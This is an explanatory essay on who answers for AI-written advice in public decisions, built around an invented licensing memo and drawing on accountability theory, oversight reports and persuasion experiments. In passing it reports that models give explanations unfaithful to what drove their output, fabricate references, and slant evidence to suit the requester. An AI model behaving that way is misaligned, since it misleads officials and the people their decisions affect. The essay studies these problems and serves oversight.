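# Accountability for the influence of persuasive AI outputs on institutional decisions

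## What accountability means when a machine gives the advice

Public bodies, courts, hospitals and firms increasingly make decisions after reading text that an AI system wrote, such as a summary of a case file, a risk assessment or a draft of the reasons for a decision. Much of this text comes from general-purpose models, usually large language models, which attempt any task a user describes in words. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) finds that the technology is being offered to British police for drafting reports, triaging demand and summarising intelligence, and that its uptake owes as much to individual staff as to official programmes. A person still formally makes the decision. Accountability for AI advice concerns how far the text influenced that decision, and who has to explain that influence to whom.

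In an invented case, a restaurant owner applies to a city council for a late-night licence. The council's licensing officer has a sixty-page file of police letters, noise complaints and inspection reports, and not much time, so she pastes it into a general-purpose model and asks for a risk memo. The two-page memo is well organised. It describes the premises as showing "a pattern of escalating non-compliance" and recommends refusal. The three councillors on the panel read it, talk for ten minutes and refuse the licence. In their letter, they repeat the phrase about escalation but don't say where it came from.

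Four of the five incidents happened under the previous owner. The memo contains no false statements, but it omits the change of ownership, which is on page 41 of the file.

The owner appeals and asks who concluded that she was a risk. The councillors made the decision and the officer passed on the analysis, but none of them did the analysis, and the company that sells the model has never heard of the restaurant.

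### Running the memo through Bovens's definition

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and writers on AI have since adopted this definition. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday political use of the word, which covers almost anything good about a government and so doesn't help establish whether a particular official is accountable. The forum can be a court, an auditor, an inspectorate or a parliamentary committee, and a public body usually faces several at once. The consequences need not be formal, and many ombudsmen secure redress even though they cannot punish anyone. But if no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information.

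Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements. In the restaurant case, applying them to the refusal gives a different result from applying them to the memo behind it.

| Element | The panel and its refusal | The model and its memo |
|---|---|---|
| An actor facing a forum | Councillors, before the court that hears the appeal | No actor; a court cannot summon software |
| A duty to come forward | Yes, once the owner appeals | None |
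| Explanation and justification | Reasons in the letter, which lean on the memo | Fluent reasons on request, with no assured link to how the memo came about |
| Conduct to explain | The vote | A text that nobody at the council composed |
| Questions from the forum | The court can question the councillors | Anyone can type a question; the reply is new text |
| Judgement | The court can find the refusal unreasonable | The court can find the memo misleading |
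| Consequences | A quashed decision, censure, lost votes | None that a model could suffer |

The entries on explanation and questioning are the most misleading, because a model appears to partly satisfy them. When someone asks for the reasons behind a recommendation, it gives a courteous, structured reply within seconds. Relins and Birks collect the evidence against trusting that reply. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' written step-by-step reasoning frequently does not reflect the factors that determined their output, and Arcuschin and colleagues found in 2025 that this also happens with commercial models in realistic use. A justification requested weeks later for an appeal is even further removed from those factors, because it comes from a new prompt and possibly a newer version of the model.

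Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same scheme to AI in general and insists on the last element: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He proposes that a forum put its questions about the AI to a responsible party, such as the developer or the operator, rather than to the system itself, and that it be able to sanction that party. This is sensible, but in the restaurant case it leaves open the owner's question of which party is responsible.

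Printing "prepared with AI assistance" at the top of the memo would have helped a little. The court would have known what to ask about, but it would still have needed someone who could answer. Bovens calls openness a prerequisite of accountability but insists that it is no substitute, since information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it.

The middle column is also less sound than it looks. The councillors can explain their vote by pointing to the escalating pattern, but when the court asks why those incidents count against this owner, they can only point back to the memo. If they would have granted the licence without the memo, it influenced their decision. Influence here means the difference between what people decide with an AI output and what they would have decided without it. An accountability gap is influence for which no person or body can effectively answer.

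### The human adviser

Officials have always relied on other people's analysis, and this is generally accepted. Suppose the council had hired a consultant who wrote the same two pages with the same omission. Her name would be on the cover. Her professional association could discipline her, and she would have declared that she does no work for the bar across the street. At the appeal, a lawyer could show her page 41 and ask why she left it out. Her answer might be poor, but it would be about something she did. Bovens gives the example of medical errors, where a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish exactly how far one physician's performance met professional standards.

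None of this applies to a model. It has no registration to lose and no interests to declare, though the company that sells it has many interests. The reader also loses a way to judge the advice. Relins and Birks observe that when a colleague argues a point well, that is some reason to trust the conclusion. They hold that a model's output lacks this connection, because the fluency that makes the text convincing does not depend on whether the text is reliable.

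But human advisers are often less accountable than this comparison suggests. Ministers to the Chinese emperors could reportedly expect to be mutilated or pickled in brine when policy went wrong. By contrast, the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed in *The Responsibility of Advisers* (2004) that advisers to modern governments are commonly not held responsible at all for decisions that officials make on their advice. Thompson thinks this is far too generous, and that advisers are not excused merely because someone else made the decision. He rejects three excuses, based on causation, intention and the adviser's role, because each treats one feature of the relationship as the only test of responsibility.

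Even the generous convention has an exception. If the adviser deceives the official, or goes wrong in a way the official could not have been expected to allow for, the adviser takes the blame instead. Suppose the adviser is a model, and the councillors say they had no reason to suspect an omission in a clear and well-organised memo. That defence may be fair. If it is, they are not to blame, just as they would not be if a consultant had written the memo, but there is no consultant to blame in their place.

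### Influencing a decision without making it

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a paper about automated security testing, quotes a 1970s IBM manual for the principle that a computer can never be accountable and so "must never make a management decision". The city council complied with this principle, since the computer supplied advice but made no decision. The principle does not cover advice.

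In an automated decision, the output determines the outcome, as when software rejects every application that scores below a threshold. When the output only influences the decision, a person still decides, but differently than they would have without it. A rule that applies only when a machine decides alone stops applying once a person signs, however little that person added. A rule that requires a human signature as a safeguard puts a person in the position where influence occurs. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how an operator may, as a result, remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts attention and confidence in ways that shape the operator's judgement.

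Existing rules also miss the memo because their drafters had a different kind of tool in mind. Relins and Birks trace the safeguards in public-sector AI guidance back to narrow systems, each built for a single task, such as matching faces or estimating the risk of reoffending. A narrow system produces a score or a category. Auditors can break down its error rate by ethnicity or age, and one can say concretely what the system contributed and who answers for acting on it. A score also looks like something to evaluate, whereas two pages of good prose look like a colleague's work. Such prose has no agreed standard of correctness either, since every fact in it can be right while the selection misleads, as happened with page 41. Relins and Birks find that some guidance documents engage seriously with the difference, while others treat general-purpose AI as a minor variation on narrow systems.

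The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most rules to addressing influence. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises it, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively, halt it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. But these requirements apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can tell from the tool alone how much is at stake. Their example is a summary of an incident report, which is a mere administrative convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. The licensing officer would probably have called her memo a convenience too.

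A persuasive output is AI-written text that tends to change what its reader believes or decides, whether or not anyone intended it to. Good advice does this too, so it can be right for AI text to persuade. If the memo had put the change of ownership in its first line, it might have moved the panel just as far in the other direction, and rightly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) separates rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the reader's decision-making. The paper adds that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and that rational persuasion can do harm when the information is incomplete. For example, someone can have excellent reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal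 and not know about the child's allergy.

The memo seems closer to the meal than to a con. That matters for regulation because the draft EU ban that El-Sayed and colleagues quote targeted subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and an unplanned omission would hardly qualify. Persuasiveness is still relevant to the risk. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, cited by Relins and Birks, Hackenburg and colleagues found that adjustments that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But a forum that asks only whether the text was persuasive will flag very good advice as well as very bad advice.

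### Why nobody ends up answering

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. In the restaurant case, the officer, three councillors, whoever approved the software and whoever trained the model all contributed. In the 1990s, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing and added three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as nobody's fault, they blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

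A forum's simplest response, in Bovens's account, is to hold the organisation responsible as a whole, which spares a court from sorting out who did what. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects to stopping there, because everyone inside is then equally guilty or equally excused. He thinks individuals are responsible for more than people assume, provided one rejects some familiar pleas, such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Any of the three councillors could say this, so if it excuses one it excuses them all. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. No one person caused "the refusal", but someone put an unchecked summary into the panel's papers, and someone with authority over the office allowed that to become normal practice. The second person interests Thompson more, because someone can still be responsible for how an organisation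 works when no individual can be held responsible for a particular result.

The problem of many hands arises when too many people are candidates for responsibility, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be no candidate when a machine can learn. Responsibility requires control, and the operating manual ordinarily settles who has it. If the machine behaves as the manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences; otherwise, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagines a lift that continually adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift was not defective, and nobody could have predicted what it did, so on his account nobody can justly be blamed.

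The argument applies only partly to the memo. Matthias's lift adjusts itself while in use, whereas an office chatbot does not normally retrain itself between memos, and a memo, unlike a lift, has no effect until a person acts on it. The point about the manual still applies. Relins and Birks write that a general-purpose model has "no defined operational scope". No manufacturer specified what the model should do with a licensing file, so nobody can show that the officer misused it or that the model malfunctioned.

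Philosophers have argued about this gap ever since. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places them between fatalists, who think nothing can close it, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. Much of the debate concerns blame, which an institution often doesn't need to settle. John Danaher's definition is more relevant here. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he defines an accountability gap as a case where there is no one to provide a public account of the harm. Such a gap can exist even when everyone agrees on whom to sue.

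Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to absorb a crash, except that the human protects the technology's reputation. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But management had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the shutdown and had kept the reactor running.

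The licensing officer is an obvious person to blame in the same way. She pasted in the file, she is junior, and dismissing her would let the council say it had dealt with the matter. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not see the water, she could have turned to page 41. How much blame she deserves depends on how much time she had and what her managers had told her about the tool. Investigators will learn neither if they stop once they have identified her.

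The economist Dan Davies gives the broadest account in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), where AI is only one example. He describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that break the link between a decision and the people it affects, so that their complaints cannot change how the system operates. Even a rule book can be one. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, an essay on the book, imagines a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve a balance sheet. Guests then wait for rooms that are not ready, and the desk clerk can offer them a voucher but cannot pass their anger upwards. One practical test for the council is whether the office would change how it produces its next memo if the restaurant owner won her appeal. If she gets her licence but the officer keeps pasting files into the same tool with the same request, the arrangement is still an accountability sink.

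### The objection that someone is always responsible

Some people find all this overblown, because the council chose to use the tool and so the council answers for it. Tigard (2020) states the general position in his title, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, and *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues for it. The argument is that an AI system is not an agent, so humans still control it even when their control is indirect. Nothing would have happened if somebody hadn't pressed start, and pressing it was the last relevant act of will before the harm. By this reasoning, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can be to blame when it kills the wrong person. Practical guidance tends to be consistent with this view. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), written for policymaking, require a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed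 to, and rule out transferring that responsibility to the model. There is also legal precedent for holding a company liable for its chatbot's advice.

This view of liability seems mostly right, and it is a useful answer to anyone who says "the computer did it". The council refused the licence, so it should defend the refusal. How to divide the cost between the council and the vendor is a separate question, which law and contracts can settle without requiring an explanation from anyone.

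The objection leaves out explanation. In the restaurant case, the officer pressed one start button when she entered her request, and the councillors pressed another when they voted. The vote was the last relevant act of will, so the argument selects the councillors, who knew least about how the memo came to be written. They can accept responsibility but cannot explain why page 41 is missing. A forum that asks for reasons and gets an apology has obtained two of Bovens's elements, judgement and consequences, without the explanation that should come before them.

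Naming a responsible person does not fix this unless that person can answer for the advice. Under the CRAFT principles, accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. Matthias raises the difficulty in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if such experts were available, nobody would need the machine. Relins and Birks make the same complaint about AI-written analysis. To find an error, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out afresh. To answer for the memo, a named officer would have had to read most of the sixty pages, and she used the model because she had no time to read them.

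The objection also assumes that the forum knows there is something to ask about. The council's letter never mentioned the memo. A court that doesn't know about the memo will question three councillors about the escalating pattern, and they will defend that pattern in good faith as their own conclusion.

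## Finding where AI text enters a decision

Someone has to find AI advice before anyone can be held accountable for it. In the restaurant case, a court could find the memo more easily by working backwards from the refusal than by asking the council which AI systems it had bought. The council would answer that question with a list of products, and the court would learn nothing about the memo.

### Working backwards from one decision

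To find where AI text entered a decision, a reviewer can list everything the decision-maker read before making it, including emails, slides and chatbot answers read only on screen. For each item, the reviewer asks who wrote it, with what tool and from what sources. The reviewer then asks the same about those sources, stopping at material that somebody recorded first-hand, such as an inspector's own notes.

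On the first pass, the restaurant panel's list has one important item, the licensing officer's memo. The second pass examines the file behind the memo. A constable may have drafted the police letters with an approved chatbot, and some of the noise complaints may have come from a campaign website that writes them for people. The memo would then be an AI summary of text that was already partly AI-written. These earlier steps matter because, according to Relins and Birks, a general-purpose model's weaknesses carry through to the end of a chain even if it performs only one step, such as writing a summary that a later stage acts on. They would therefore treat the whole chain as general-purpose AI.

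It is better to ask people what they had open while they were writing, and to ask for the prompt, than to ask "Did you use AI?" People who think of a chatbot as a kind of search or spellcheck will honestly answer no to that question. Each answer needs a note of the evidence for it, since a saved log is much better evidence than a hunch about the prose style.

The list should include things that never reached the decision-maker. Relins and Birks describe an AI system whose triage of incoming police reports looks routine but keeps pushing one category of crime down the queue. The software has still influenced the decisions of a supervisor who never sees those reports.

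AI text can reach a decision by five routes, and an inventory of purchased systems can miss all of them.

| Route | Where to look | Why an inventory misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Official tools | Account logs, saved prompts, earlier drafts | It names the product, but not the documents that staff made with it |
| Staff using chatbots on their own initiative | Chat histories on personal accounts, the person's own recollection | The institution bought nothing |
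| Reports from contractors | The contract, the contractor's drafts and working notes | The institution bought a report, so the purchase counts as consultancy |
| Submissions from outside | Sender details, replies from the people named as senders | Somebody else bought the tool |
| AI summaries of genuine evidence | The original documents, read beside the summary | The feature often comes inside software that staff already use |

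### Official tools and the search-engine comparison

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health service for former soldiers. It gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) that the department had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools. The inspectors therefore looked at an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. They classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes.

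VA was already piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a product built for the same kind of work, which listens to an appointment and drafts the entry for the medical record. VA classed it as high-impact, a federal category that requires testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. The department did not put the chat tools in that category, so those requirements never applied to them, even though a doctor could use them to get much the same note.

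VA's AI leaders compared using a chat tool to using a search engine, and they stressed the individual user's responsibility. This comparison lowered scrutiny because a search engine returns links to pages other people wrote, which the user opens and judges, so the institution seems to have little to test. The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a chat tool transforms its sources into new text, such as a record entry written from a transcript. The comparison describes how staff put a question to the tool, but the risk depends on what they do with the answer. If they put it in a patient's record, the next clinician to open the record may well take it for a colleague's account of the visit.

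The inspectors found no injured patient and no mention of AI in the patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The lack of reports is very weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which notes a chat tool had written. The inspectors did find that staff used the tools for clinical work without labels or the safeguards for high-impact AI, to an extent nobody could measure. The claim that this endangers patients is an inference, but a reasonable one given the published error rates for such tools. The department accepted the three recommendations, the first only in principle, and aims to act on them by April 2027.

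An inventory can miss advice even when the law behind it is broad. A California statute covers automated systems that "assist or replace" officials' discretionary decisions where the effects are legal or similarly significant, which ought to include much advice. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six high-risk systems in use, based on a survey of 182 state agencies. That is progress from a year earlier, when the state reported none, according to Johnson in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. But each agency decides for itself whether a system counts. In one screening question, the department asks whether the output is simple and leads to an immediate decision, or is more complex and feeds a wider review. An agency could easily take the second answer as a reason to leave a memo-writing tool off the list.

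Some of the omissions are odd. California State University's entries include a tool that detects AI writing in students' work, but not the university's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT, as Stocktonia (2026) points out. The law also doesn't cover the courts, although those in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and produces research memos.

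### Chatbots on staff initiative, and bought reports

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, asked Germany's digital ministry for the prompts that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had given to chatbots in his official capacity. The ministry replied that there were none. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He dictates rough ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and repeats the process, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* argues that this use is hard to separate from his job as minister. That seems right, though neither he nor the ministry identified a decision that a chatbot changed.

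Outsiders have had little success obtaining prompts. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to get seven fairly simple questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Purchase records are also of little help when a tool costs a department nothing extra. Redbox, the UK government's own chatbot, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become freely available to many departments.

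Staff can also use an approved tool for tasks well beyond those approved. Derbyshire Constabulary, an English police force, allowed officers to use Copilot from May 2025 for work such as drafting reports and summarising information. The police watchdog is now investigating a senior detective who allegedly used it to assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The watchdog has made no finding. If the allegation is true, an inventory listing Copilot as a drafting tool would have been accurate but would not have revealed this use. The force identified the alleged use by reviewing the detective's AI use.

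If the allegation is true, the officer in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* would not be the only one to have misused AI. The article reports a warning from the head of the police chiefs' AI centre that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI. Copilot has also given West Midlands Police fabricated references to crowd trouble.

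There is much less public evidence about contractors' use of AI. A consultant's staff may use any model the contract doesn't forbid, and the finished report usually carries the firm's name without mentioning tools. Most known cases are embarrassing ones in which readers found invented references and the contractor had to refund the client. These cases don't show how many reports a model drafted without obvious mistakes. Anyone tracing AI text should ask for the drafts and working notes, preferably before the client makes the final payment.

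### Letters and public comments

The sender of a letter may have used AI even if nobody inside the institution has. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether US state legislators would treat AI-written letters differently from human ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, on those letters and had it write hundreds more. They then used a program to send 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators, alternating between the human and AI versions, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

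*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators replied to 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy, but somewhat lower for the AI letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as a letter from "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Others said their districts were so small that they could spot a fake from the name.

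The experiment measured replies, not whether a letter changed a vote or even whether a legislator believed it, since an office may send a polite answer to anything that looks plausible. Students wrote the human letters to order, so the experiment compared two kinds of manufactured letter. Still, it showed that these offices could not reliably filter out letters from a model that is now very old.

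Later cases involve real rules and many more comments. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted on proposed fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The regulator usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. This time more than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, and the board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. The regulator's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the comments.

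GovTech's headline, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, overstates the evidence in the story. Public records and the regulator's staff confirm the number of comments and the platform they came from. Nobody outside the campaign knows how much of the text AI wrote, and five replies cannot establish how many of the 20,000 senders were genuine. Agency insiders think the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and the consultant behind the campaign says that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the outcome. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that California lawmakers have since asked the state attorney general to investigate.

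A similar campaign reached the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for at least 85 letters that a software company using AI sent about a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The regulator's staff then recommended a one-year delay. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, used lobbying disclosures to show that Chevron gave the group about $150,000 in the quarter when the group campaigned against the rule. The group did not answer questions about what the money paid for. The order of events is on record here too, but the letters' effect on the staff is an inference.

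These cases suggest that a regulator should ask whether the person named on a letter knows about it and agrees with it. Detecting AI prose is a poor substitute, because a resident may reasonably use a chatbot to put a real complaint into words. Kreps and Kriner cite detection software with close to 90% accuracy. If such software misjudged genuine letters 10% of the time, it would cast doubt on 100 of every 1,000 real people who wrote in.

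A California bill, SB 1159, provides that an AI system is not a "person" for the purposes of public comment. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as a tool against fraudulent participation, but two civil liberties groups object that it makes it harder to take part and does little about fraud. The bill passed both houses with no votes against it and went to the governor on August 28, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). An agency could not use the bill alone to determine which of 20,000 named senders had agreed to the letters sent in their names.

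Courts also receive outside text. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports that a California appeal court has decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-based errors in four criminal cases.

### Summaries of genuine evidence

An AI summary of real evidence is harder to notice than an invented letter, because its sources all exist and, as in the restaurant memo, every statement may be correct. British asylum caseworkers now read such summaries. The document on file often has an official's name on it and looks like ordinary staff work. Only someone who compares it with the original evidence will see what is missing.

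VA OIG cites a study of clinical documentation by Asgari and colleagues, in which the model left out 3.5% of the sentences that contained relevant clinical information. Of those omissions, 17% were major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. This is about six major omissions per thousand relevant sentences. The rate may be quite different for a newer model or a licensing file, but checking each statement in a summary is not enough because it doesn't reveal what was left out.

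The prompt can also shape the result. In a small set of tests, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to help two German politicians' offices with the evidence on AI regulation. The model found strong regulation better supported for the centre-left office but favoured caution for the centre-right one, with "medium confidence" both times. The two emails used in the test also expressed opposite worries, so the politicians' names alone may not explain the reversal. In a cleaner test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. AlgorithmWatch stresses that such reversals did not happen every time. Even so, someone tracing the AI text may be unable to explain a summary's slant from the summary and its source documents without the prompt.

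### Why sorting uses by stakes fails

Many rules reserve their strictest checks for high-stakes uses. This is sensible if someone can identify those uses in advance, but people often can't tell whether a summary will have a high-stakes use.

Suppose a council clerk asks a model to summarize a year of noise complaints so that the archive is easier to search. No licence depends on the summary, so the clerk correctly records the use as low-stakes. Eight months later, the licensing officer pastes the summary into a restaurant's file. The same text now influences whether the owner keeps her business, but no rule required the officer to reclassify it, and the clerk doesn't know that anyone is relying on it.

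This difficulty is why Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can tell the stakes from the tool alone. They add that many small uses can matter more than one conspicuous system. If every officer in a police force drafts and summarises with AI, everything the force knows gradually passes through it, and an audit limited to high-stakes systems would examine almost none of that.

The federal test that VA applies can also miss the influence of persuasive summaries. It treats a use as high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. A persuasive summary can change a decision without anyone regarding it as the principal basis, because the reader believes the basis is the underlying evidence. This problem also arises in the inspectors' own work. They used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, checked that its output matched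 the sources, and classed this as not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. They disclosed the use and had colleagues review the prompts, which is more than VA asked of its clinicians. But a doctor could make the same argument about a chatbot's summary of a patient's history, and checking output against its source is better at catching invented details than omissions.

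Relins and Birks suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. That would cover low-stakes documents that later inform serious decisions, but an email about parking would need the same care as a risk assessment. A less burdensome rule is to check each document when it enters the file for a serious decision. Somebody would ask who wrote it, with what tool and from what sources, whatever its original purpose. This works only if staff label AI-written text when they produce it, even for low-stakes uses.

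### The tariff formula

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on a long list of countries, including some very poor ones that bought almost no American goods. Observers soon worked out that the administration had divided the US trade deficit in goods with each country by US imports from that country and halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. A country that sold the US $10 billion of goods and bought $4 billion would have a ratio of 60% and face a tariff of 30%. Observers also found that several chatbots gave essentially this formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, but warned that it was simplistic and risky.

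The tariffs, the formula and the chatbots' answers are observations, but the claim that officials got the formula from a chatbot is an inference. AlgorithmWatch finds it plausible but calls the example "admittedly unprovable". The formula may resemble the chatbots' answers for other reasons. An official could have devised such a simple ratio unaided, or the officials and the models may both have drawn on the same older writing about trade. The people testing the chatbots also knew which answer they were looking for, which makes it easier to find a prompt that produces it.

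Chat histories from before the announcement, or the drafts and emails of the staff who calculated the rates, could settle whether a chatbot supplied the formula. A prompt from March with the formula in the reply would be strong evidence that one did. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence against it, because someone could have used a personal phone. Even an official who saw the formula in a chatbot's answer might have chosen it without the chatbot.

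## Measuring how far AI output moves a decision

Researchers can't observe the decision officials would have made without an AI output, so they estimate its influence by randomly assigning who gets the AI text and comparing the groups. They have done this on a large scale with members of the public discussing politics, but much less often with officials deciding cases.

### How persuasive a model can be

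Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 19 language models and 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. Averaged across the experimental conditions, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would have moved people 15.9 points.

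Officials read memos more often than they debate with a chatbot, so a side result may be more relevant to them. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chatting with the same model moved people 2.9 points, or 41%, further than reading the message, which implies that the message alone moved them roughly 7 points.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to provide information and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for information, compared with 78% when it asked for something else. The errors don't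 seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but changed no more minds. More likely, a model asked for many facts runs short of true ones, so the amount of detail in a memo isn't a sign of care.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments. The 6,923 participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

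| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also judged accuracy poorly, since their sense that their partner had lied or invented things had almost no correlation with the share of false claims in the conversation.

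In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 people who responded, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI had raised far more money for a charity than professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading is reassuring for elections that are months away, but it matters much less for a licensing panel that votes ten minutes after reading the memo. The restaurant would still be without its licence even if the councillors' opinions drifted back by the following spring.

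### From survey volunteers to officials

These figures don't give the share of decisions that a memo would change, because a shift in opinion doesn't always change a vote. A councillor who moves from 70 to 79 in favour of refusal still votes to refuse, while one who moves from 46 to 55 may switch sides. The same nine-point shift could therefore change most of a panel's decisions or none, depending on how many cases start out close. The researchers had also instructed their models to persuade, whereas the licensing officer asked hers only for a risk memo.

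Officials could be harder to persuade because they have a file to check, a legal test to apply and perhaps a court that will read their reasons. But the British volunteers already had opinions about immigration and taxes, while the councillors had probably never thought about this restaurant. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. Workload matters too. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain. The paper adds that language models give fluent explanations with their advice, and that these explanations make the advice more credible.

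Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. It also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce the opposite fault, an unwarranted refusal to use algorithms. The results are encouraging for professions that train people to make decisions, but licensing panels rarely receive training comparable to a military education.

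Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested public-sector decisions more directly in the Netherlands. Their participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed that a human expert had. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias, though the algorithm may still have influenced people's decisions.

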